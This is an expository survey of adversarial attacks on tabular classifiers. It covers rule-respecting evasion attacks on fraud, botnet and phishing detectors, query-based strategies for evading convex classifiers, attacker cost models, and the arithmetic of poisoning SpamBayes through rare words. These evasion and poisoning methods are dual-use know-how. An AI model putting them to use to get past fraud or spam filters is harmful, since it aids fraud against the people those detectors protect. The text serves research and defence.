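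A larger example combines the protocol with three services. SSH (remote login) uses only TCP, NTP (setting clocks) uses only UDP, and DNS (looking up internet addresses) can use either. Given one flow of each of the four valid kinds, the algorithm learns exactly these restrictions. But if the data contained no DNS flow over TCP, the algorithm would also learn the false rule that DNS requires UDP.

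This danger grows as the rules get stricter. Sheatsley and colleagues control strictness with a number *k*, the most values that a rule may list for any one feature. For example, the rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" lists two services, and is another way of saying that SSH requires TCP. At the strictest setting, a rule may list all but one of each feature's values. Only a record with all the omitted values breaks such a rule, so the rule forbids a single combination. The algorithm deletes the rule if that combination occurs in the data. The surviving rules therefore forbid every combination that does not occur in the data, which amounts to memorising the dataset. Ten features with ten values each give ten billion combinations. A dataset of 100,000 records contains at most one in 100,000 of them, and the rules would reject all the others.

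At the loosest setting, k = 1, a rule lists only one value per feature and forbids every record that has none of them. Such a rule forbids so much that valid records often break it, and it is then discarded. Sheatsley and colleagues used this setting in their experiments because it restricts the attacker least, which is the worst case for the defender. But it can also let invalid records through. In their example, the four valid flows break all six possible rules about protocols and services, so a flow that used SSH over UDP would pass.

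On real data, the loosest setting still produced 5,330 rules for network flows and 1,995 for web pages, some of them phishing pages. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected only 1.7% of the test flows and 0.45% of the test pages. Some of the rules reflected how the internet works, such as one requiring that a flow carry zero bytes if the other side rejected the connection. Others described what attackers in the dataset happened to do. One of these held almost only for flows from scans for open services, and a new attacker could violate it without violating any protocol.

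### The argument that rules make a domain robust

Sheatsley and colleagues tested projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges all the features in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Up to 82% of the altered records broke the learned rules. They then gave the invalid records to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver could change up to a fifth of the features, or two of the 10 or 11 in each dataset, starting with those that satisfied the fewest rules. After this repair, the classifiers recovered up to 34% of accuracy.

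They concluded that constrained domains are inherently more robust than unconstrained ones such as images. The argument runs as follows:

1. In domains such as network traffic, rules make many feature vectors impossible.
2. Standard attacks ignore the rules, so much of what they produce is impossible.
3. A watchful system can discard an impossible record, so that record poses no risk.
4. When a solver changes the records to obey the rules, the classifier labels many of them correctly again.
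5. Attackers in such domains therefore have a much harder task, and the domains are more robust.

The first two premises are well supported. The third holds if someone performs the check, or if the system computes the features itself from real traffic, which rules out impossible records.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks because Sheatsley and colleagues counted a record as correctly classified when the solver failed to repair it. On the phishing data, where the 34% recovery occurred, the solver failed for about 40% of the records at high attack strengths. Much of the recovery may therefore be due to the limits of a solver that could change only two features.

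The inference to the conclusion is even weaker, because it generalizes to any attacker from an attack that ignored the rules until the end. The share of invalid records depends heavily on the attack. The same study's new attack, which changed one feature at a time, is a counterexample. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

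Rules that tie features together only remove possible changes, so an attacker who could try every permitted change would trivially do no better with the rules than without them. The dispute is about how many successful changes remain.

In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues found that an attack could obey the rules and still succeed more than 95% of the time on network traffic, about as often as on images. The attack enforced the rules after every change. For example, if it switched a flow's service from TFTP, which uses UDP, to FTP, which uses TCP, it also switched the protocol and set every feature that TCP flows can't have to zero. They concluded that "constraints do not appear to make a domain robust". In their 2021 study, they learned richer rules but also cut the network data from 41 features to 11, because the time needed to learn rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

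Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, challenged the 2021 result. They kept the rules from Valiant's algorithm but replaced the attack with one designed for tables of mixed data. The new attack produced records that both fooled the classifier and obeyed the rules in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60% in earlier work.

### Attacks that obey the rules

Chernikova and Oprea's attack, FENCE, groups features that depend on one another into families. At each step it finds the feature that would most affect the classifier's label, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family. If it adds connections, for example, it also updates their total, average, minimum and maximum. The feature vector therefore satisfies the rules throughout the search. Against a detector of botnet traffic, adding 12 connections was enough to get one malicious example classified as benign.

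*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced MOEVA, an attack that imitates evolution. It combines and mutates altered vectors, then selects those that are best at fooling the classifier, staying close to the original and breaking few rules. MOEVA doesn't need to know how the classifier's score changes with each feature, so it also works on decision trees. But it needs many attempts and is slow.

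Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, developed a faster method, CAPGD, which adapts PGD to data with rules. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the vector obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. If an altered web address had a host name of 40 characters and a total length of 35, the penalty could be 5. The attack then tries to maximise

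classification error − sum of all penalties.

After each step, CAPGD also recalculates any feature that a formula fixes exactly, such as an instalment. It shortens its steps when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. With the same rules and phishing dataset, an older version of the attack lowered one neural network's accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%.

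The full Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed, which makes it up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. On botnet traffic, CAPGD had no effect on any of five neural networks, so a tester who used only CAPGD would have called all of them robust. With the MOEVA stage added, CAA reduced the accuracy of one of them, TabNet, from 96% to zero.

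CaFA, a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns rules with methods that database engineers use to find faulty entries. These rules, called denial constraints, list conditions that must not hold together for any pair of records. One could forbid two loans with the same amount, rate and term but different instalments. Such a rule captures part of the instalment formula even if nobody knows the formula, but it catches a bad record only if the data contain a matching loan. Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule after one counterexample, but CaFA allows a few because real data contain errors. CaFA then alters the record under attack, keeping the changes few and small, and uses a solver to repair any remaining violations.

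Researchers have since used these attacks to test other kinds of classifiers. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied CAPGD and CAA to large models that learn a new table from examples supplied with each query. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used CaFA for its tests on tables so that the altered records would be valid.

### Filtering afterwards or obeying from the start

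In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues studied how much measured robustness depends on when a test applies the rules. They attacked the same neural networks in several ways, with the same limit on the size of changes. One test ran CAPGD without the rules and discarded invalid records afterwards. Another repaired each record after every step of the attack. A third added a mutability mask to these repairs, so that a borrower could change the requested amount but not the credit bureau's data.

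The datasets included IEEE-CIS, a collection of online card transactions, and loans from Lending Club, an American lending company. The table gives averages over three runs. A valid success is a record that obeys all the rules and changes the classifier's prediction.

| Data | When the test applied the rules | Altered records that were valid | Successes that were valid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
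| Loans | Afterwards, as a filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Loans | During the attack | 77.6% | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| Loans | During the attack, with mask | 100% | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | Afterwards, as a filter | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| IEEE-CIS | During the attack | 45.3% | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | During the attack, with mask | 100% | 100% | 4.3 |

On the loan data, a tester who only filtered out invalid examples would find about four valid successes in a test set of some 26,800 loans and might call the classifier safe. But the count was low because the attack was poor, not because the classifier was strong. An attack that ignores the instalment formula has almost no chance of satisfying it by accident. When the attack recalculated the instalment after each step, it had more than 500 times as many valid successes.

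On the loan data, the mask limited the attacker to fewer features, but it removed the invalid records and left the number of changed predictions almost the same. Without the mask, 2,071 successes were valid, which was 73.2% of the total, so the attack changed about 2,830 predictions. With the mask, it changed 2,832, all of them valid.

A mask can help an attack whose repair step is incomplete. On the loan data, the repair step enforced mainly the instalment formula, so the attack could still break other rules, for instance by raising the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. The mask freezes features from the credit bureau at their original values. Since the original record was valid, rules that involve only frozen features stay satisfied. An attacker with perfect methods would gain nothing from a mask.

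On IEEE-CIS, the mask also made every altered record valid, but the total number of changed predictions fell from about 198 to about 4. The classifier relied mostly on features that a fraudster can't change, such as the payment platform's internal risk data. Zeng and colleagues also scored how well each model ranks the rare bad cases above the good ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The masked attack lowered this score only from 0.433 to 0.412 on IEEE-CIS, but from 0.308 to 0.105 on the loans, the same drop as the attack without rules or mask caused.

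Zeng and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the overlap between the features an attacker can change and the features the model uses to predict. This explains their results better than the idea that constrained domains are inherently robust. The attack could learn to obey the rules of both datasets, but IEEE-CIS was the only one where limits on control left the attacker with little influence over the features the classifier relied on.

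The numbers are imperfect estimates of real fraud because they include every changed prediction. Some may be good loans that the attack made look bad, which no borrower would want. The attack could also change each numerical feature by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, regardless of what the change would cost. But smaller results on simulated card fraud fit the pattern. Filtering left no valid successes, enforcing the rules during the attack produced 17, and the mask reduced these to 13.

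The ranking of the models can depend on when the rules are applied. Zeng and colleagues also ran an attack on IEEE-CIS that needs only the models' outputs. When every altered record counted, a neural network ranked first and the decision-tree model XGBoost last. Filtering out the records that broke the rules reversed the order. After filtering, the neural network scored 0.432, nearly the same as its 0.433 on unaltered data, so the filtered ranking mostly shows how well the models work when nobody attacks them.

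### Defences under the same rules

Zeng and colleagues then compared defences, using the masked attack wherever the data had rules. Adversarial training, which adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data, was the best defence for the neural network. It raised the score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated fraud data. It didn't help on a fourth dataset, whose anonymised features have no known rules. The training and the test both used versions of CAPGD, so the results don't show how well the defended models would resist a search such as MOEVA.

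Clipping numerical inputs to within three standard deviations of the average did not help. An attack that moves values by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push them past that limit, while clipping removes information from some legitimate transactions with extreme values. On the simulated fraud data, clipping lowered the score from 0.501 to 0.326. Averaging the predictions of three different models was also unreliable. It scored highest on the anonymised data, with 0.794, but only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS.

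The failed check tested one feature at a time. Recalculating the instalment from the amount, rate and term would catch nearly all the loan records from the attack that ignored the rules, but none from the masked attack, because those records satisfy the formula.

### More than 200 models

FraudBench covers only financial data. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five tasks. It attacked only records from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as botnet traffic or rejected loans. In the medical task, this class was patients who would not survive intensive care, so the task tests sensitivity to altered data more than a plausible crime. The table shows the range of accuracy across five types of network with ordinary training.

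| Task | Features | Rules | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Loans | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

A network's accuracy before an attack poorly predicted its accuracy under attack. The five networks for detecting phishing addresses were within 2 percentage points of each other before the attack and almost 50 points apart under it. The number of rules did not predict it any better. One network lost all its accuracy on the botnet data, which had 360 rules, while hardly any attack succeeded on the malware data, which had 7.

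The malware result doesn't prove that rules protect malware detectors. Each rule involves most of the 24,222 features, which makes it hard to satisfy after a change, but the test also limited the distance between the original and altered vectors to 0.5. Many of the features record whether a program uses a particular system function. If the features are scaled from 0 to 1, switching one of these yes-or-no features creates a distance of 1, so the limit alone would have prevented the change.

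Adversarial training usually helped. On phishing addresses, it raised accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 56.7% for the weakest network and from 58.0% to 90.0% for the strongest. There were exceptions, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it improved robustness in every case. One loan network's accuracy under attack fell from 53.6% to 12.1% because adversarial training had ruined its ordinary accuracy too.

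They also compared attacks that respected the rules with attacks that ignored them. Among networks with ordinary training, how well a network resisted one kind was unrelated to how well it resisted the other. A designer who chose a network for its resistance to rule-breaking attacks could therefore end up with one that resists rule-respecting attacks poorly.

Researchers disagree about how ignoring the rules skews a test. Simonetto and colleagues find that it makes classifiers look more robust than they are, while Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, warn that it can make intrusion detectors look more vulnerable. Both can be right because they assume different ways of counting invalid records. If an invalid record counts as a success for the attacker, the test includes attacks that nobody could carry out. If it counts as a failure, as in *TabularBench*, an attack that ignores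 the rules fails through mistakes that a more careful attacker would avoid. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study explains how it treated invalid records.

### How often studies check

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed or applied attacks on tables of data. In 44 of them, the researchers dealt with validity in some form:

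| What the study enforced | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Type and range of each feature, including valid categories | 38 |
| Which features the attacker can change | 33 |
| Rules between features | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

Rules between features were the least common, probably because they take the most work. Of the 28 studies, 19 enforced them explicitly, with repair steps, solvers or penalties. Researchers usually wrote these rules by hand. Thirteen studies, including some of those 19, used a less direct method, most often a generative model that learns to imitate real records and should therefore produce valid ones. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

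The gaps persisted in 2026. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that some of the flows from their unrestricted attacks could not exist, because the number of packets limits the number of bytes per packet. They also argue that changing few features, or changing them in a particular pattern, does not make an attack more realistic, because neither ensures that the values are consistent. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) lets the attacker change every feature and recommends that future tests enforce mutability, types, ranges and rules between features.

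Software that performs such checks automatically may make them more common. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool that gives less weight to altered records when they are invalid or too far from the original. Its test for invalid records covers only categories, requiring every column to contain a 0 or a 1 and exactly one column per category to contain a 1. The test would reject a card that is 0.6 Visa, but not a 9,000 loan that still shows an instalment of 332.

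## Changes that are possible but costly

A mutability mask allows many changes that are hard to make in practice. A fraudster can pay with a different card, for example, but must first get one. Cost measures how hard a change is, from zero for a change that takes no effort to infinity for a change to a feature that nobody can alter.

### The cheapest way past a classifier

Let c(x, x′) be what the attacker pays to turn an input with feature vector x into one with feature vector x′. The attacker's problem is to

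minimise c(x, x′), subject to g(x′) = harmless.

Suppose a linear classifier flags an input, and the score must fall by at least 3 before the input passes. The attacker can change four yes-or-no features:

| Feature | Fall in score | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The lowest-cost evasion changes B, C and D, which lowers the score by 3.5 at a cost of 4. If the defender freezes D, changing B and C lowers the score by only 2.5, which is not enough, so the attacker has to change A and either B or C. The lowest-cost option is then A and C, at a cost of 11. If the attack is worth 8 to the attacker, freezing D turns a profit of 4 into a loss of 3.

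Freezing A instead would not make evasion any harder, even though A affects the score most, because the easiest evasion leaves A unchanged. The value of freezing a feature depends on how hard it would be for the attacker to make a substitute change.

The defender also doesn't need to make D impossible to change. If changing D costs d, the minimum cost of evasion is the smaller of 3 + d and 11. Any d above 5 makes an attack worth 8 unprofitable, and raising d beyond 8 has no further effect because the attacker would switch to A.

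### A game and a search

In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated evasion as a game in which every change has a cost. The defender starts with a classifier built without considering attackers, then works out the best response of an attacker who knows that classifier. The defender then builds a second classifier to detect malicious inputs altered in that way. In the example, it would be more likely to classify an input as malicious if B, C and D had the values the attacker would give them. According to Huang and colleagues, the method detected optimal evasions of the original classifier. The attacker can then respond to the second classifier, and later researchers looked for equilibria, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The game does not limit the number of queries because the attacker already knows the classifier.

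Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked in 2005 how an attacker without this knowledge could find a cheap evasion. Their attacker can submit a feature vector and learn whether the classifier flags it, which counts as one query. They call the cost of the cheapest evasion the minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, and let the attacker settle for any evasion x′ with

c(x, x′) ≤ (1 + ε) · MAC.

If the lowest-cost evasion has a cost of 4 and ε is 0.25, any evasion with a cost of at most 5 is near-optimal. Lowd and Meek consider a class of classifiers easy to evade if the number of queries needed to find one grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the square of the number of features.

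They proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are easy to evade in this sense when the cost of each change is proportional to its size. Their method finds a point on the boundary between flagged and passing inputs, then searches along each feature to work out the classifier's weights. The number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of steps in each search.

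### Classifiers with one convex class

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. For the PCA detector of network traffic, the traffic it accepts as normal is the convex class.

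They write the cost as a weighted sum over D features:

c(x, x′) = c₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + c_D|x′_D − x_D|.

An infinite weight represents a frozen feature, which the search simply leaves out. If the flagged class is convex, the search works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest evasion and picks a cost C between them.
2. The attacker spends all of C on raising one feature and submits the result, then does the same for lowering it. Covering every feature takes 2D queries.
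3. If the classifier flags all 2D inputs, convexity implies that it also flags every mixture of them, and so everything that costs C or less. C becomes the new lower bound.
4. If one input passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs C, which becomes the new upper bound.
5. The attacker repeats the procedure until the upper bound is at most 1 + ε times the lower bound.

If the bounds start at C⁺ and C⁻, the number of rounds is

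L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up.

With 100 features, bounds of 1 and 1,000, and a margin of 10%, L is 7, so the attacker needs at most 200 × 7 = 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, which is 100 in this example.

This search doesn't require learning the classifier's whole boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex class. A defender therefore can't assume that a classifier that is hard to copy is also hard to evade.

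The evasion it finds changes only one feature, because when features can take any value, an attacker whose costs add up in this way does best by changing only the feature that has the most effect per unit of cost. The attacker in the four-feature example couldn't do this because a yes-or-no feature can change only once.

Freezing 60 of the 100 features may make evasion much more costly or impossible, but it also cuts each round of this search from 200 queries to 80.

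The search is much slower when the passing class is the convex one. All 2D test inputs may then be flagged even though a mixture of them would pass, so step 3 fails. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised method that samples points from the passing class and repeatedly cuts away parts of it that are too costly. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is about 459 million for the PCA detector's 54 features. At one verdict every five minutes, they would take more than 4,000 years. This is only a rough upper limit for one method, and another might need far fewer queries, but it shows that a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical.

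### The choice of cost changes the answer

The search is fast for a convex flagged class because the cost is a sum of separate changes. Suppose the attacker's cost is instead the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Nelson and colleagues prove that every method then needs, in the worst case, at least

α^((D − 2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

This number grows exponentially with the number of features and also depends heavily on how close to the minimum the attacker wants to get. The table applies their results to 100 features, again with starting bounds of 1 and 1,000.

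| Evasion the attacker will accept | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 times the minimum cost | At least about 10³⁷ |
| Up to 2 times the minimum cost | At least about 1.3 million |
| Up to 11 times the minimum cost | At most 1,400 |

The last row uses the same search as before. Its test inputs give a weaker lower bound when the cost is Euclidean, but the bound is off by at most a factor of √D, which is 10 here. A proof that near-optimal evasion is infeasible therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can accept a cost well above the minimum.

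### Fewer queries and lower standards

Huang and colleagues argue that real evasion is harder than this theory suggests, because an attacker must submit real emails or programs instead of chosen vectors, and can't submit very many of them. A spam filter may have hundreds of thousands of features, so its attacker may need the number of queries to grow more slowly than the number of features. They say near-optimal evasion is impossible under that limit, even against a linear classifier.

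Real evasion is also easier because the attacker doesn't need to find the lowest-cost evasion or prove that a better one doesn't exist. The attacker can stop searching after finding any evasion with an acceptable cost. Huang and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number of queries and asking how far an attacker can reduce the cost within that limit.

How long an attacker should search depends on how often they can reuse the result. Suppose each message that gets through earns v, the changes to each message cost c, and the attacker makes k queries at a price of p each. If N messages get through before the filter changes, the profit is

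N(v − c) − pk.

Let v be 8 and p be 1. A thorough search of 1,400 queries finds an evasion that costs 4 per message, while a quick search of 100 queries finds one that costs 6. The thorough search earns more only if more than 650 messages get through. Frequent filter updates therefore make a thorough search less worthwhile, even if the filter is no harder to evade.

### Why distance is a poor measure of cost

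Most attack studies limit the distance between the original and altered feature vectors instead of working out what the changes would cost. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) traces this practice to image recognition. Early research on evasion used costs, but researchers largely abandoned them after others discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to images could fool neural networks. A small distance between two images is a rough sign that people won't notice the difference.

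Imperceptibility is hard to apply to a table of transactions. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether changing the amount from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, should count as imperceptible. The answer doesn't matter much, because a fraudster can benefit from a large change, such as getting $2,000 past the detector instead of $200.

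Distance is also a poor measure of what a change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues estimate that a fraudster pays $0.10 to make a payment appear to come from another type of device, $0.20 to use a different email provider and about $20 to get another type of payment card. When categories are stored as yes-or-no columns, each of these changes switches one column off and another on. All three changes cover the same distance, √2, although the most expensive costs about 200 times as much as the cheapest.

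For numerical features, the distance depends on the units. A $1,000 change in income is a distance of 1,000 if a lender records income in dollars, but a distance of 1 if the lender records it in thousands of dollars. Researchers usually divide each feature by its standard deviation to put features on a common scale. But the standard deviation measures how much a feature varies between people, not how hard it is for one person to change it.

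*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) tested a credit-scoring model by letting every changeable feature move by up to 0.05 on such a scale. The attack increased the lender's expected loss by about 5%. A lender can use that figure to decide how much to spend on prevention, but it doesn't measure the money or effort the attack would take. The same 0.05 limit could apply to a number the applicant types into a form and to one that takes months of repayments to change.

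Unlike a distance, the cost of a change also often depends on its direction. Someone can close a bank account in a few minutes but can't quickly acquire one that is ten years old. Kireev and colleagues allow different costs for increasing and decreasing a feature, but in their experiments they always add up the costs of the separate changes, which can give the wrong total when one purchase changes several features. For instance, a fraudster who buys a used phone may get a new device type and a new phone number for one price.

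### Costs and gains in dollars

Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's utility as the gain from a successful attack minus its cost:

u(x′) = gain(x′) − c(x, x′).

An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ will spend up to the gain minus τ. The budget therefore varies by input, whereas a limit on distance is usually the same for every input. A fraudster might pay $20 for a new card to make a $500 purchase, but not to make a $15 one.

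Their attack changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that improves the score most for its cost. In the four-feature example, it would pick C and D, then B, which is the cheapest evasion. With D frozen, it would pick C, then B, and then A, for a total of 13 instead of 11. In their tests, its typical evasion cost no more than the cheapest possible one, and the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few evasions cost more than 100 times as much as necessary.

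They tested it on IEEE-CIS, the collection of online card payments that FraudBench also used, and on a set of Twitter accounts that includes bots. For the payments, the attacker's gain was the transaction amount, and the attacker could change only the device, email provider and card type. For the bots, the gain was the number of followers, in effect valued at a dollar each, and the costs came from estimated black-market prices for accounts. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against inputs the classifier had labelled correctly, averaged over three types of classifier.

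| Most the attacker would spend | Card payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed limit ($10 for payments, $1,000 for bots) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| Higher fixed limit ($30 for payments, $10,000 for bots) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| No more than the gain | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| No limit | 68.2% | 87.0% |

An attacker with unlimited money could disguise 87% of the bots, but could disguise only about 22% without losing money. A test that ignored the attacker's gain would have made the detector look much weaker than it is against someone seeking a profit.

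The card payments show the opposite problem. A $10 limit rules out a new card, so the attacker could change only the device and the email provider, at a total cost of at most $0.30. These changes evaded the classifiers 45% of the time. FraudBench's masked attack, which limited numerical changes to a tenth of a standard deviation, had hardly any success on the same dataset. The two tests used different models and let the attacker change different features, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they show that how secure a fraud detector appears can depend heavily on which changes the tester allows.

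The average profit on the card payments ranged from about $10 to $125 per attack, depending on the classifier. These figures are probably too high because they leave out failed attempts, the risk of arrest and the cost of searching. Kireev and colleagues note that a tester could subtract the expected cost of being caught. The search uses the classifier's exact score for each transaction submitted, and altering one input can take thousands of scores. A payment company would probably notice someone making thousands of test payments.

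Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a detector that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Overestimating the costs is the dangerous error. In the four-feature example, a defender who believed that changing D cost 10 would calculate that the cheapest evasion cost 11 and consider an attack worth 8 unprofitable. If changing D actually costs 1, the cheapest evasion costs 4 and the attack is profitable.

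Estimates of an attacker's costs can also become too high as prices fall. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) valued a phisher's time at $100 an hour and compared mass emails with emails tailored to each victim. It estimated that automating the research on victims would reduce the time cost of tailored phishing to about that of mass phishing. A defence that relied on the effort of writing a convincing personal email would then lose most of its value, even though the features and the filter stayed the same.

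### How much effort real attackers make

Many attacks in the research literature use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each feature changes the classifier's score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for evidence that criminals do the same. They found no incident that involved gradients.

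Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

The experts saw only pages that the system was uncertain about, so this evidence would miss an attacker who used gradients well enough to get a confident "harmless" verdict. Such an attack might not reach an incident database either, because to the victim it would look like any other phishing page that the filter missed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

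The number of queries is an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. An attacker who pays for skilled labour by the hour might well prefer the third-place team's result.

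Researchers seldom count the labour that an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

Large services can also make query-based attacks harder. The first layers of Facebook's spam defence are designed to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The system's response takes time and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. The spammer also has to get past every layer, while most studies attack a single classifier.

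*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, many of them from a public catalogue run by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, likewise notes that the threats academics study do not always match how organisations use AI.

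The more recent evidence is mostly argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't see or query the model and the features depend heavily on one another. It considers simple changes made without knowing or querying the model a more practical threat. However, the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, so that claim still rests largely on evidence from 2022.

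An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still be effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could make random changes and keep the best result, much as a gradient attack does. The study also found that, even in a gradient attack, testing more candidates at each step eventually brought diminishing returns. North and colleagues' port-scanning program also worked without gradients, learning from verdicts alone.

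The cost model predicts this preference for simple tactics when they work. An attacker who can get through with changes the model scores at 4 has no reason to make changes it scores at 11, so defenders who see only the easier attack can't tell whether a more valuable target would have justified the harder one. If they block the easier changes, some attackers will give up and others may start to optimise. The old phishing tricks of 2022 are therefore good evidence of what defenders should fix first, but they reveal little about how much effort attackers would make against a detector that blocked them.

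## Where the data conflict with the learner's assumptions

The effort an attack takes also depends on the data the learner already has. A hundred poisoned messages barely change SpamBayes' score for a common word, but they can turn a rare word from a mild sign of legitimate mail into a strong sign of spam. Huang and colleagues call this third consideration "contrasting data distributions". A distribution describes which values occur in the data and how often. Every learning algorithm relies on assumptions about the distribution, and an attacker can look for places where those assumptions are already false or make them false.

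### A common word and a rare one

Huang and colleagues call email sparse because most emails contain only a tiny share of the words that could occur in one. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its popularity rank, so the 1,000th most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the 100th. A mailbox therefore holds a lot of evidence about a few words and hardly any about most others.

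With the default settings that Nelson gives, SpamBayes' smoothed score for a word is

f = (0.5 + n·P) / (1 + n),

where P is the word's raw score, 0.5 is the prior belief and *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word. Suppose a mailbox holds 10,000 messages, half of them spam. An attacker sends 100 messages that contain both a common word and a rare one, and the user marks them all as spam.

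| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Ham containing it | 1,000 of 5,000 | 2 of 5,000 |
| Spam containing it, before | 200 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| Score before | (0.5 + 1,200 × 0.167) / 1,201 = 0.17 | (0.5 + 2 × 0) / 3 = 0.17 |
| Spam containing it, after | 300 of 5,100 | 100 of 5,100 |
| Score after | (0.5 + 1,300 × 0.227) / 1,301 = 0.23 | (0.5 + 102 × 0.980) / 103 = 0.98 |

The two words start with the same score, but the first word's score is based on 1,200 messages and the second's on only 2. The prior is meant to make the filter cautious about rare words, and before the attack it supplies a third of the weight in the rare word's score. After the attack it supplies less than 1%, because the formula gives the attacker's 100 messages the same weight as any others.

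Ten attack messages would raise the rare word's score to 0.81. Raising the common word's score to 0.5 would take 1,000 messages, and no number of messages could raise it above about 0.83. The common word occurs in a fifth of all ham, so even if every spam message contained it, its raw score would be 1 / (1 + 0.2).

### Poisoning all the rare words at once

An attacker who has poisoned nearly all of a language's rare words doesn't need to know which ones a message will contain, although poisoning just one achieves almost nothing. If a language has 100,000 words and follows Zipf's law exactly, the 50,000th most common word makes up about one word in 600,000, and a 200-word email has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing it. But the 90,000 least common words together make up about 19% of all text, or 38 words of that email. Real messages repeat words more than this calculation assumes, but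 most will still contain several rare ones.

The attack can greatly raise a single message's score. For example, a legitimate email might have ten scored words, five like the common word in the table and five like the rare one. Before the attack, SpamBayes gives it a score of about 0.01, well inside the range for ham. Afterwards, the score is about 0.88, just below the spam threshold of 0.9. With six rare words and four common ones, it would exceed 0.95.

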